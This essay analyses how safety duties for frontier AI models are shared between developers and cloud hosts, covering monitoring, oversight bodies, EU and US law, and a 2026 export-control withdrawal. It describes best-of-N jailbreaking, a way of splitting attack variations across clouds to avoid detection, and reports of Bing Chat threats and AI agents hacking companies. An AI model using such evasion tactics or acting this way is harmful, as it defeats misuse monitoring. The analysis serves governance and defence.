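In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act differently. He rejected blaming whoever was at the top, since that person may have known nothing about the decision, and blaming everyone collectively, since that treats an official who objected the same as one who did the damage.

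In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh wrote that companies that supply AI to one another can usually see their direct suppliers and customers but little beyond them, a limit they called the "accountability horizon". For example, Amazon may know that it sells Claude to a software company without knowing that a hospital uses that company's product to sort patients. The same year, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus published interviews with 27 AI engineers, who often thought that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should answer the questions in ethics guidelines. The interviews can't show how common this attitude is at Microsoft or Amazon, but they show how it can arise among people who are doing their own jobs properly.

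### One model from developer to user

Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5.1 and decides what protection it needs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models whose capabilities call for extra precautions, including Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These two share an underlying model, but Anthropic added safeguards to Fable, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos.

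Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, does some testing of its own. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections on the earlier Fable 5. Herzog gave no test results, and Amazon earns money from selling the model, but her post is evidence that a second company examined the safeguards.

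AWS runs the model in an account that it owns and that AI developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Before sending a first request, a customer normally has to let AWS keep and review its traffic. The customer must also follow Anthropic's usage policy, because Amazon's terms make each developer's policy binding. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, quotes the clause in full.

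Safeguards check each request as it arrives. When Fable 5 launched, harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health went to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to AWS's announcement. AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. AWS staff may read whatever the checks flag, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Several parties can cut off access to the model. A customer's administrators can block it for their own organisation, and AWS can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers, citing a US export-control directive. AWS had to carry out the withdrawal. If it had been slow, Anthropic would have had to rely on its contract, since Anthropic can't enter the account where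 the model runs.

Other cloud services divide safety work differently. On Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic operates the model on Azure and is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Automated safeguards there can send flagged content to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had refused to use Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure. Its employees review suspicious traffic, and OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts.

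| Route to the user | Who runs the model | Where the traffic stays | Who reads flagged traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable from Anthropic | Anthropic | With Anthropic | A small group of Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | In AWS | AWS staff | AWS |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic, on Azure | In Azure, with exceptions for flagged content | Anthropic's Trust and Safety team | InfoQ |
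| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | In Azure | Microsoft staff | Microsoft |

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint procedure to follow before releasing OpenAI's models, which Microsoft (2023) described in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. They set it up in 2021, before any regulation required it, and called the joint body the Deployment Safety Board.

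Microsoft and OpenAI jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before a "downstream deployment", such as its use in a Microsoft product. The board might therefore have had to review the same model more than once. Part of its task was to find out what the model could do, since a developer does not know all of a new model's abilities when training ends.

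Teams from both companies prepared detailed documents for the board, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of releasing models. The documents recorded how the companies had identified, measured and managed risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The board reviewed several frontier models in this way, including GPT-4.

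Microsoft then reviewed the model separately inside each product, where it could add more protections and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, a search assistant that used GPT-4, Microsoft and OpenAI first attacked the model together, and a Microsoft team then attacked the whole application. Microsoft measured how often the application produced harmful or unsupported answers. It added filters and hidden instructions, limited the length of conversations and released the product in stages.

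A review of this kind can find problems that tests on the model alone would miss. For example, a model that answers safely on its own might follow malicious instructions on a web page it reads when used in a search assistant. But Microsoft's review did not find every problem. In February 2023, Bing Chat produced threats and declarations of love in long conversations with early users, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns.

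Microsoft's description of the board leaves out the thresholds, the members and the voting rule. Either company could have blocked a release if each had half the votes and a release needed a majority, but not if the board only gave advice. Whether the board's decisions were binding matters more than the quality of the documents, because a thorough review may change nothing if managers can ignore it.

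It is unclear whether the board still exists. The last detailed public account of it is from October 2023. In May 2026 Mira Murati, who left OpenAI in 2024, testified that Altman had wrongly told her a model could skip a safety board, apparently this one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the final decision on deployment to Microsoft's own executive officers or their delegates and does not mention a joint body. This is only weak evidence that the board has ended, because the framework mainly covers models Microsoft develops itself. Neither company appears to have announced that the board has closed.

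If the board still meets, it covers less than it did. In 2021 Microsoft was the only large company selling OpenAI's models, so a joint review covered every main route to the public. OpenAI now also sells through Amazon and Google, which had no part in the board, and Microsoft sells Claude and its own models.

### What the platform companies' frameworks cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with published safety policies for their most capable models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind. These policies generally commit a company to test for certain dangerous capabilities and to add protections, or stop, if it finds them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind wrote theirs mainly for models they train themselves.

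Microsoft's framework sets the clearest threshold for release. It tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft first runs general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft examines it more closely and rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It can release a model only after reducing every risk to low or medium, and promises to pause development and deployment if it can't.

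Another developer's model comes under these rules when Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, which took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third is 2 × 10²⁴. Using the rule C ≈ 6ND, Microsoft could fine-tune it on

2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹²

tokens, or 3.3 trillion, before it reached the threshold. A company that adapts a model to write better spreadsheets would normally use a tiny fraction of that. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute the developer used, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which would raise the limit for this model to about 5.6 trillion tokens. Hosting Claude without fine-tuning it would not trigger this rule at all. Microsoft's broader AI governance programme does apply to whatever it deploys, but the framework sets no level of danger at which Microsoft would refuse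 to host someone else's model.

Amazon wrote its framework for "frontier models developed by Amazon" and has applied it to its Nova Premier model. Google DeepMind's framework also covers the models Google trains. Customers have to accept a separate agreement, the Advanced AI Safety Addendum, for models that Google hosts. Google Cloud applies the addendum to all versions of Claude Mythos and Fable and to four families of OpenAI's GPT models.

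Google logs every prompt and response sent to those models for up to 30 days. For most of its own Gemini models, it logs prompts only if an automated check finds something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from that logging by default. A bank that dislikes logging therefore has a reason to choose Gemini over Claude. Anthropic's own retention rule explains at least part of the difference, so Google did not necessarily design the addendum to disadvantage a rival. Even so, a developer's safety rule can lead customers to choose the platform owner's competing models instead.

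The platform companies have good reasons to leave most testing to the developer, which knows how it trained the model and can change it. Full testing by three cloud companies would also be expensive and might find little new. But the arrangement depends on the developer's tests being good enough for uses that only the cloud company knows about.

### Misuse monitoring when the cloud company sees the traffic

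Some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A filter that checks requests one at a time and keeps no record can't detect the pattern. With a record, a company could flag any account that sends more than 200 variations. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on every platform. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this kind of attack as one reason, and its other examples are espionage by governments and data extortion.

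An attacker could stay under the limit of 200 by sending 100 variations through each of three clouds. The chance of success would still be 95%, but no cloud company would see enough variations to flag the account. To detect the attack, someone would have to combine information from all three, and Anthropic is the only company that supplies all of them with Claude.

At first Anthropic could have done this, at least for Bedrock. When Fable 5 launched, customers had to let AWS share their traffic with Anthropic, and the data left AWS's security boundary. AWS later changed the arrangement, and its *Data retention* describes the old sharing setting as a "legacy" option that no longer sends anything to Anthropic. AWS staff now carry out the human review that Anthropic requires as a condition of access, and the content stays in AWS.

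Anthropic therefore sets the requirement and AWS fulfils it. AWS may be better at spotting a suspicious account, because it can see what else the customer does on its cloud, but Anthropic probably knows more about how people attack Claude. The change protects customers' privacy, but makes it harder for Anthropic to learn from the attacks that got through or to check how carefully AWS reviews attacks.

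It is unclear what customer data Anthropic can see on Google's cloud. Google Cloud tells customers they must share their Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic tells them retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google's instruction may be out of date, since it names Fable 5 but not the later versions. It is also possible that Anthropic's automated tools examine the logs without moving them, since Google says that both it and the developer run such tools. Customers who need to know would have to ask both companies.

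Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review for OpenAI's models on Azure. Automated checks may continue while the model is answering, and if they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer or ask it to turn human review back on. Customers with very sensitive data may have the strongest reason to seek this exemption, but if someone steals their passwords, investigators will have less of a record to examine.

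OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for a way to detect patterns of misuse without holding customers' data. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across related interactions. It sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a design that keeps the logs in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Anthropic's automated systems scan the logs and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

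Sending warnings to the customer first should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the people running the account were misusing the model. Anthropic keeps its real-time filters and its power to enforce its rules, which helps, but those people would still be the first to read the warning.

Anthropic has also made an exception that lets eligible customers use Fable on Bedrock without any retention until the end of 2026, while it builds the system. It evidently judged the risk from these customers acceptable for a few months, even though it had cited the danger of stolen passwords as one reason for retention.

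### Usage rules and military customers

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military use of its models until January 2024, when OpenAI replaced the ban with narrower rules against uses such as developing weapons. In 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed people, that the US Defense Department had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2023, while the ban was in force. The Intercept had already published a presentation from October 2023 in which Microsoft suggested using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to help train software for managing battles. Microsoft told The Intercept that this was only an example of a possible use.

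The report of access is credible because Microsoft confirmed to WIRED that it had made the Azure service available to the US government in 2023. It is less clear whether anyone broke OpenAI's ban, because Microsoft had its own licence to sell the models and said that its own terms governed the service. Microsoft still checks use of OpenAI's models on Azure against its own code of conduct and product terms. The Defense Department could therefore have used the models without agreeing to OpenAI's policy. If so, the ban covered OpenAI's direct customers but not those of its largest partner, which few readers of the policy would have guessed.

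Amazon's terms close this gap for Bedrock by making the developer's policy part of the customer's contract. AWS warns public-sector customers that developers restrict uses such as surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing. Developers can grant exceptions to some of these restrictions but not others. AWS advises customers not to spend engineering effort on a model whose developer doesn't permit their intended use.

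Even a binding rule is hard to enforce if nobody can see how the customer uses the service. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said that it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Microsoft could stop this use, but it acted on information from journalists. A developer whose model runs on a customer's classified network would have even less information about how the model is used.

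In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department clashed over the rules for using Claude, which had reached classified systems through partners, including Amazon and the software company Palantir. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's rules had still applied, at least on paper, when partners supplied the model, since otherwise the department would have had no need to demand that Anthropic change them.

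### The security of weights in partners' data centres

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without filters, logs or usage rules. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a gigabit-per-second connection. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to a megabit per second, copying would take more than 18 days, giving the operator a much better chance of noticing. Microsoft expects to need physical limits of this kind for models that pose a critical risk.

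In 2023 Microsoft said it encrypted weights in storage and, where applicable, while moving them between systems. It gave staff access to its data centres only for an approved reason and a limited time, and kept records of their requests. Its 2026 framework requires high-risk models to be protected against most cybercrime groups and insiders. AWS uses a design called zero operator access, intended to keep its own staff away from customers' data. Amazon (2026) has extended this design to the chips that run OpenAI's models on Bedrock.

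These measures protect well against outsiders, but it is harder to protect weights from the cloud company that owns the data center. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a chip has to use the decrypted weights to run the model. Some newer chips can keep the decrypted weights in a protected area of memory and prove to the developer what software is running on the chip. But if the cloud company designed the chip, the developer still has to trust that company to have designed these protections properly.

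In 2025 Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitments. Anthropic had promised to protect its most capable models from attackers including corporate espionage teams. It runs those models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. Habryka argued that a skilled team at one of these companies, with its executives' support and physical access to the machines, could probably extract the models' weights.

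An Anthropic security executive replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for its partners, but could not discuss particular partnerships. This answers the charge that Anthropic had lowered its standard for cloud companies, but it doesn't establish that the protections would withstand an attack by the host itself, which was Habryka's main concern.

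The disagreement depends partly on who counts as a "sophisticated insider", a group Anthropic had excluded from the attackers it promised to stop. An Amazon engineer with authorised access to the machines might count, but a team that Amazon's executives assembled to steal the weights looks more like corporate espionage, even if its members work in the same building. If that reading is right, Habryka's conclusion is plausible, though he had no inside knowledge of the protections. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so his argument applies to the promise it made in 2025.

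Amazon also has strong reasons not to steal from Anthropic. If it did, its shares in Anthropic would lose much of their value, and cloud customers would stop trusting it with their secrets. These reasons make theft by the company very unlikely, but they do little to deter a single employee working for a foreign government.

Each cloud that Anthropic adds also creates another place from which the model's weights could be stolen. If three hosts each had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

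### Are two reviewers safer than one?

Microsoft's product reviews and AWS's red team give some models a second check. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of dangerous faults. If two such reviewers work independently and both must approve the release, they both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the faults. But if the second reviewer mainly reads the first one's documents, and so misses 80% of the faults that the first one missed, they both miss 16%, which is little better than the 20% for one reviewer.

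Two reviewers can be less safe than one if each relaxes because the other is checking. If each then misses a fault 45% of the time, both miss it about 20% of the time, even if their mistakes are independent. That is no better than one careful reviewer who misses 20% of faults, and any further relaxation makes the pair worse. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites, warning that extra guards can share a common weakness, leave the work to one another, or encourage managers to take more risks.

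The calculation also assumes that either reviewer can stop the release. If two companies hold the weights and each can release the model alone, the public gets the dangerous model whenever either company misses the fault, which happens 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. A joint board with a veto for each side would let either company stop the release, while two separate licences could let either company release the model alone.

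The public evidence does not show which effect is larger in these partnerships. The Deployment Safety Board reviewed documents that both companies had helped prepare, so its members may have shared the same blind spots. Microsoft's product reviews looked more independent, because Microsoft was testing something OpenAI had not built. AWS's work on Fable falls between the two, since its team examined the safeguards but also helped Anthropic improve them. A second reviewer probably adds most when it tests different things from the first and can refuse to release the model.

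### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both developers gave outsiders closer access in autumn 2026. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

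These assessors can examine the model that a partner receives, but probably not everything the partner does with it. Treating METR's staff as Anthropic employees would not give them access to Bedrock's logs, because Anthropic's employees have none. METR could not check how quickly AWS reviews a warning, or how often AWS staff wrongly dismiss one. METR might see more on Foundry, because Anthropic operates the model there. Assessors at OpenAI face a similar limit on Azure, where Microsoft does not share customers' prompts with OpenAI.

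METR could pay for Claude on each cloud like any other customer and send the same dangerous requests to every version, which would reveal differences between the filters. It would need an agreement with AWS or Microsoft to learn how they deal with a real attacker. Amazon has already given METR outputs from its own Nova Premier model to assess. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for independent assessment by qualified third parties, with more outside scrutiny as risks grow. But neither company appears to have given outside assessors comparable access to its monitoring of the models it hosts for other developers.

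## Legal responsibility for a shared model

AWS reviews suspicious Claude traffic because Anthropic makes this a condition of selling its most capable models. Laws on advanced AI, by contrast, put most of their duties on the company that trained the model. These laws are simple to apply when one company does everything, but harder when a second company changes and sells the model and a third builds a product on it.

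Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A cloud company fine-tunes it on engineering manuals, using another 10²⁴ operations, and sells access to the fine-tuned model under its own brand. A software firm then builds the branded model into an assistant for factory mechanics. If the assistant gives dangerous advice, a regulator would have to decide which of the three companies to hold responsible.

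### Model providers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, a category that includes the foundation models OpenAI and Anthropic make. A provider develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

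In the example, the developer is the provider of the original model, even if it has no office in the EU. If the cloud company had only hosted the model, it would probably not be a provider. In the Commission's closest example, a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository and remains the provider. The comparison is imperfect because a repository mainly stores files, while AWS runs Claude and charges for it. But AWS sells Claude under Anthropic's name, and the Act defines a provider partly by the name under which a model is offered.

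A company that commissions a model and sells it under its own name is the provider, even if another company trained it. This could matter for Apple, which is basing its own foundation models on Google's Gemini. If Apple commissioned Google to train those models, Apple appears to be the provider. If Apple adapted a finished Gemini model, whether it is the provider depends on how much it changed the model.

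### The one-third threshold for fine-tuning

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its safety framework. In the example, this threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The cloud company used 1% of that amount, so it does not become the provider of a general-purpose model, and putting its brand on the result should not change this.

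If the cloud company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the developer used, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, one-thirtieth of the threshold in the example. A cloud company that fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would pass the fixed threshold but not the one in the example, so the developer could make it a provider by keeping the training compute secret.

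A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed a systemic risk, however, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for the modified model. The Commission expects few companies to cross the threshold at present.

It can also be unclear who modified a model, for example when a customer chooses the training data but the developer's computers change the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. On Bedrock, AWS runs models in an account that their developers cannot access, so this factor would support treating AWS as the modifier if it fine-tuned a model there.

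### Who must give documents to whom

The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and provide this on request to the EU's AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or to national authorities. It must also publish a summary of its training data and give information about the model to companies that want to build AI systems with it. The software firm is the provider of such a system because it sells the mechanics' assistant, so it can complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules.

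The developer's documents describe the original model, but the software firm uses the version that the cloud company fine-tuned. Because the cloud company stayed below the threshold, the rules for model providers do not require it to document its changes. If it sells access to the model without an application, it may not be the provider of a system either. The software firm might then have to rely on its contract to find out whether the fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards.

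Incident reports raise a similar problem. The AI Office counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, which the provider must report. If someone copied Claude's weights from an Amazon data centre, Anthropic would have to tell the AI Office, but Amazon would probably find out first.

### What the Commission can enforce

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

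The size of the possible fine gives platform companies a strong reason to stay below the one-third threshold. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, at which it could face a fine of about $2 billion. Amazon's revenue is more than ten times as large, so its maximum fine as the provider of a modified model would exceed $20 billion.

The Commission's first targets are developers. In October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, partly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used for research before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December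 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

Partnerships also split supervision between regulators. Under the recitals to the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the AI Office has sole authority, with some exceptions, over an AI system whose model comes from the same corporate group. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise both Gemini and a Google assistant built on it. If Microsoft builds an assistant on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model, but a national authority generally supervises the assistant. The Commission can still take charge when a company builds the assistant into a very large search engine or online platform.

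### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law's duties apply to "frontier developers", meaning those who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

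SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that trained a frontier model or initiated its training, so a company that only hosts a model seems to fall outside the law. This is an inference from the definition, and no court appears to have tested it. Google could be a frontier developer because of Gemini without owing any duties under SB 53 for Claude, which it sells through the same cloud service. A platform company that ordered a model from a developer might have "initiated" its training, but one that only invested money or rented out chips probably did not.

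The fine-tuned model in the example counts as a frontier model because its total of 3.01 × 10²⁶ operations is above the threshold. But under California's definition, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. The cloud company used far less, so the duties should stay with the original developer.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a cloud company takes a month to tell the developer about a theft, the state may not hear of it for about six weeks, even if the developer meets its deadline.

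New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in March 2026, it closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, and defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained one, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If a cloud company runs a Californian model in a New York data centre, the Act covers the model, but the duties still appear to fall on the company that trained it.

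| Company in the example | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer |
| Cloud company, if it only hosts the model | Probably not a provider | Probably outside both laws |
| Cloud company that fine-tunes the model | Not the provider of a model; provider of a system if it sells an application | Probably outside both laws |
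| Software firm | Provider of the system | Outside both laws unless it trains a frontier model itself |

### Hosting contracts and indemnities

Contracts fill some of these gaps. Anthropic attaches conditions to its most capable models "wherever they're offered" (AWS, 2026), and the sellers pass these conditions on. When Microsoft's programming site GitHub began offering Fable 5, an administrator at each business customer had to switch the model on, and in doing so accepted that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic's terms then applied to the work of programmers who might never have seen them.

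Contracts also settle which company a customer can complain to. Virtualization Review's *As Fable, Mythos Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Anthropic is responsible for the promised level of service on Microsoft's Foundry, although the model runs on Microsoft's computers. AWS's *Model card Anthropic Claude Fable 5* links to the separate third-party model terms that customers must accept to use Fable 5 on Bedrock.

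An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a legal claim. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Copilot and Azure OpenAI services against copyright claims over what the models produced, if they used the filters Microsoft supplied. Anthropic made a similar promise that took effect in January 2024 and included customers who used Claude through Bedrock. These indemnities concern copyright, so they would not help a customer sued over an injury. They also do not settle how a developer and the platform company hosting its model would divide the cost of a claim.

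An indemnity can make a product less safe if it protects the company best placed to prevent the harm. Suppose a better filter would cost a developer $2 million and reduce the claims it expects to pay from $5 million to $1 million. The developer would build the filter because it saves more than it costs. If the cloud company has promised to pay all such claims, the developer saves nothing by building the filter, so the contract would also have to require it.

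Companies can't contract out of their duties to a regulator. A cloud company could agree to repay a developer's fine, if the law allows it, but the European Commission would still pursue the developer. A regulator also can't enforce a contract it isn't party to. If AWS stopped reviewing Claude traffic, Anthropic could sue or withdraw the model, but the AI Office could act against AWS only if AWS had broken a legal duty of its own.

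### The June 2026 withdrawal

The United States government tested this division of responsibility with an export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic received the order in a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

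The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and the government has not published its evidence.

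Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive. Lawyers call it an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a specific company in confidence that it now needs a licence. That night AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement. Google Cloud does not appear to have published a similar notice, but it had evidently stopped selling the models too, because Anthropic later promised to restore access there.

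No public document shows that the government gave Amazon, Google or Microsoft a separate order. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because such letters are confidential. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had sent similar letters to other developers, but they did not ask about cloud companies. As far as outsiders can tell, the hosts acted because Anthropic asked them to. They may also have had a legal reason to stop selling the models. US export rules prohibit a company from going ahead with a transaction when it knows that a violation is about to occur, so a host that continued might have risked penalties.

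That risk depends on whether using a model through the cloud counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it does not. A user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a rival abroad can train a copy of the model with enough of its answers. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving that program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules.

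Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that export law fits model weights best, but that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when the model is served over an API. But on Bedrock, the model runs on Amazon's servers. If Amazon kept copies of the weights in data centres abroad, or let foreign engineers handle them, the government would have had a stronger case that someone had exported the technology. It is unclear whether the exporter would have been Anthropic or Amazon, or whether Amazon had to delete any copies.

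The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was working on Bedrock again the next day, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The withdrawal had taken effect quickly, but every seller had an interest in cooperating. The Commission might have difficulty if it ordered a developer to recall a model and a host refused to switch it off.

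### Duties for the developer or the platform

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For faults in the model itself, that party is usually the developer, which knows the model best and can protect customers on every cloud with a single fix.

The platform company is often best placed to prevent misuse, because it knows its customers and can close their accounts. It may also be better able to pay for the harm. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company takes too little care if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and removes a 10% chance of an accident that would cost 100. The precaution saves a company that can pay the full 100 an average of 10, so the company takes it. If the company has only 30 to lose, the average saving is 3, which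 is less than the precaution costs, so the company does not take it. This argument is stronger when the developer is a small start-up than when it is Anthropic, which has large cash reserves.

A platform company that was legally responsible for every model it hosted might drop models from small developers, since it would have to examine each one and would earn little from most of them. It would also have a legal reason to delay a rival's model. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier, distributor and competitor when Amazon researchers reported the flaw in Fable in June. Amazon had a lot to lose from the withdrawal, so there is little reason to think it acted to help its own models. Its motives would be harder to judge if the developer were smaller and Amazon held no shares in it.

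Lawmakers could avoid much of this by giving hosts only the duties that depend on running the model: reporting a theft of weights promptly, keeping records of serious misuse, and cutting off access when a regulator orders a recall. None of these requires a host to judge whether a rival's model is safe to release. New York has a new state office that can write rules under the RAISE Act, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). But the Act imposes its duties on companies that train models, so the legislature would probably have to amend it before the office could regulate hosts.

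## How a partner affects when and how models are released

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 by asking each company that sold it to switch it off. Releasing a model through several companies takes similar coordination. Someone has to decide when to release the model, which service offers it first, which customers can use it, whether to publish the weights, and how to withdraw it if something goes wrong. A contract may settle some of these decisions before the model exists.

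A partner may care about only one of these choices. A cloud company might not mind whether a model comes out in March or May, as long as its customers don't get it later than everyone else. Some choices are easier to undo than others. A developer can postpone a release, add customers a few at a time, or withdraw a hosted model if the hosts cooperate, but it can't recall published weights because anyone may have copied them.

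### Parity clauses and first-release rights

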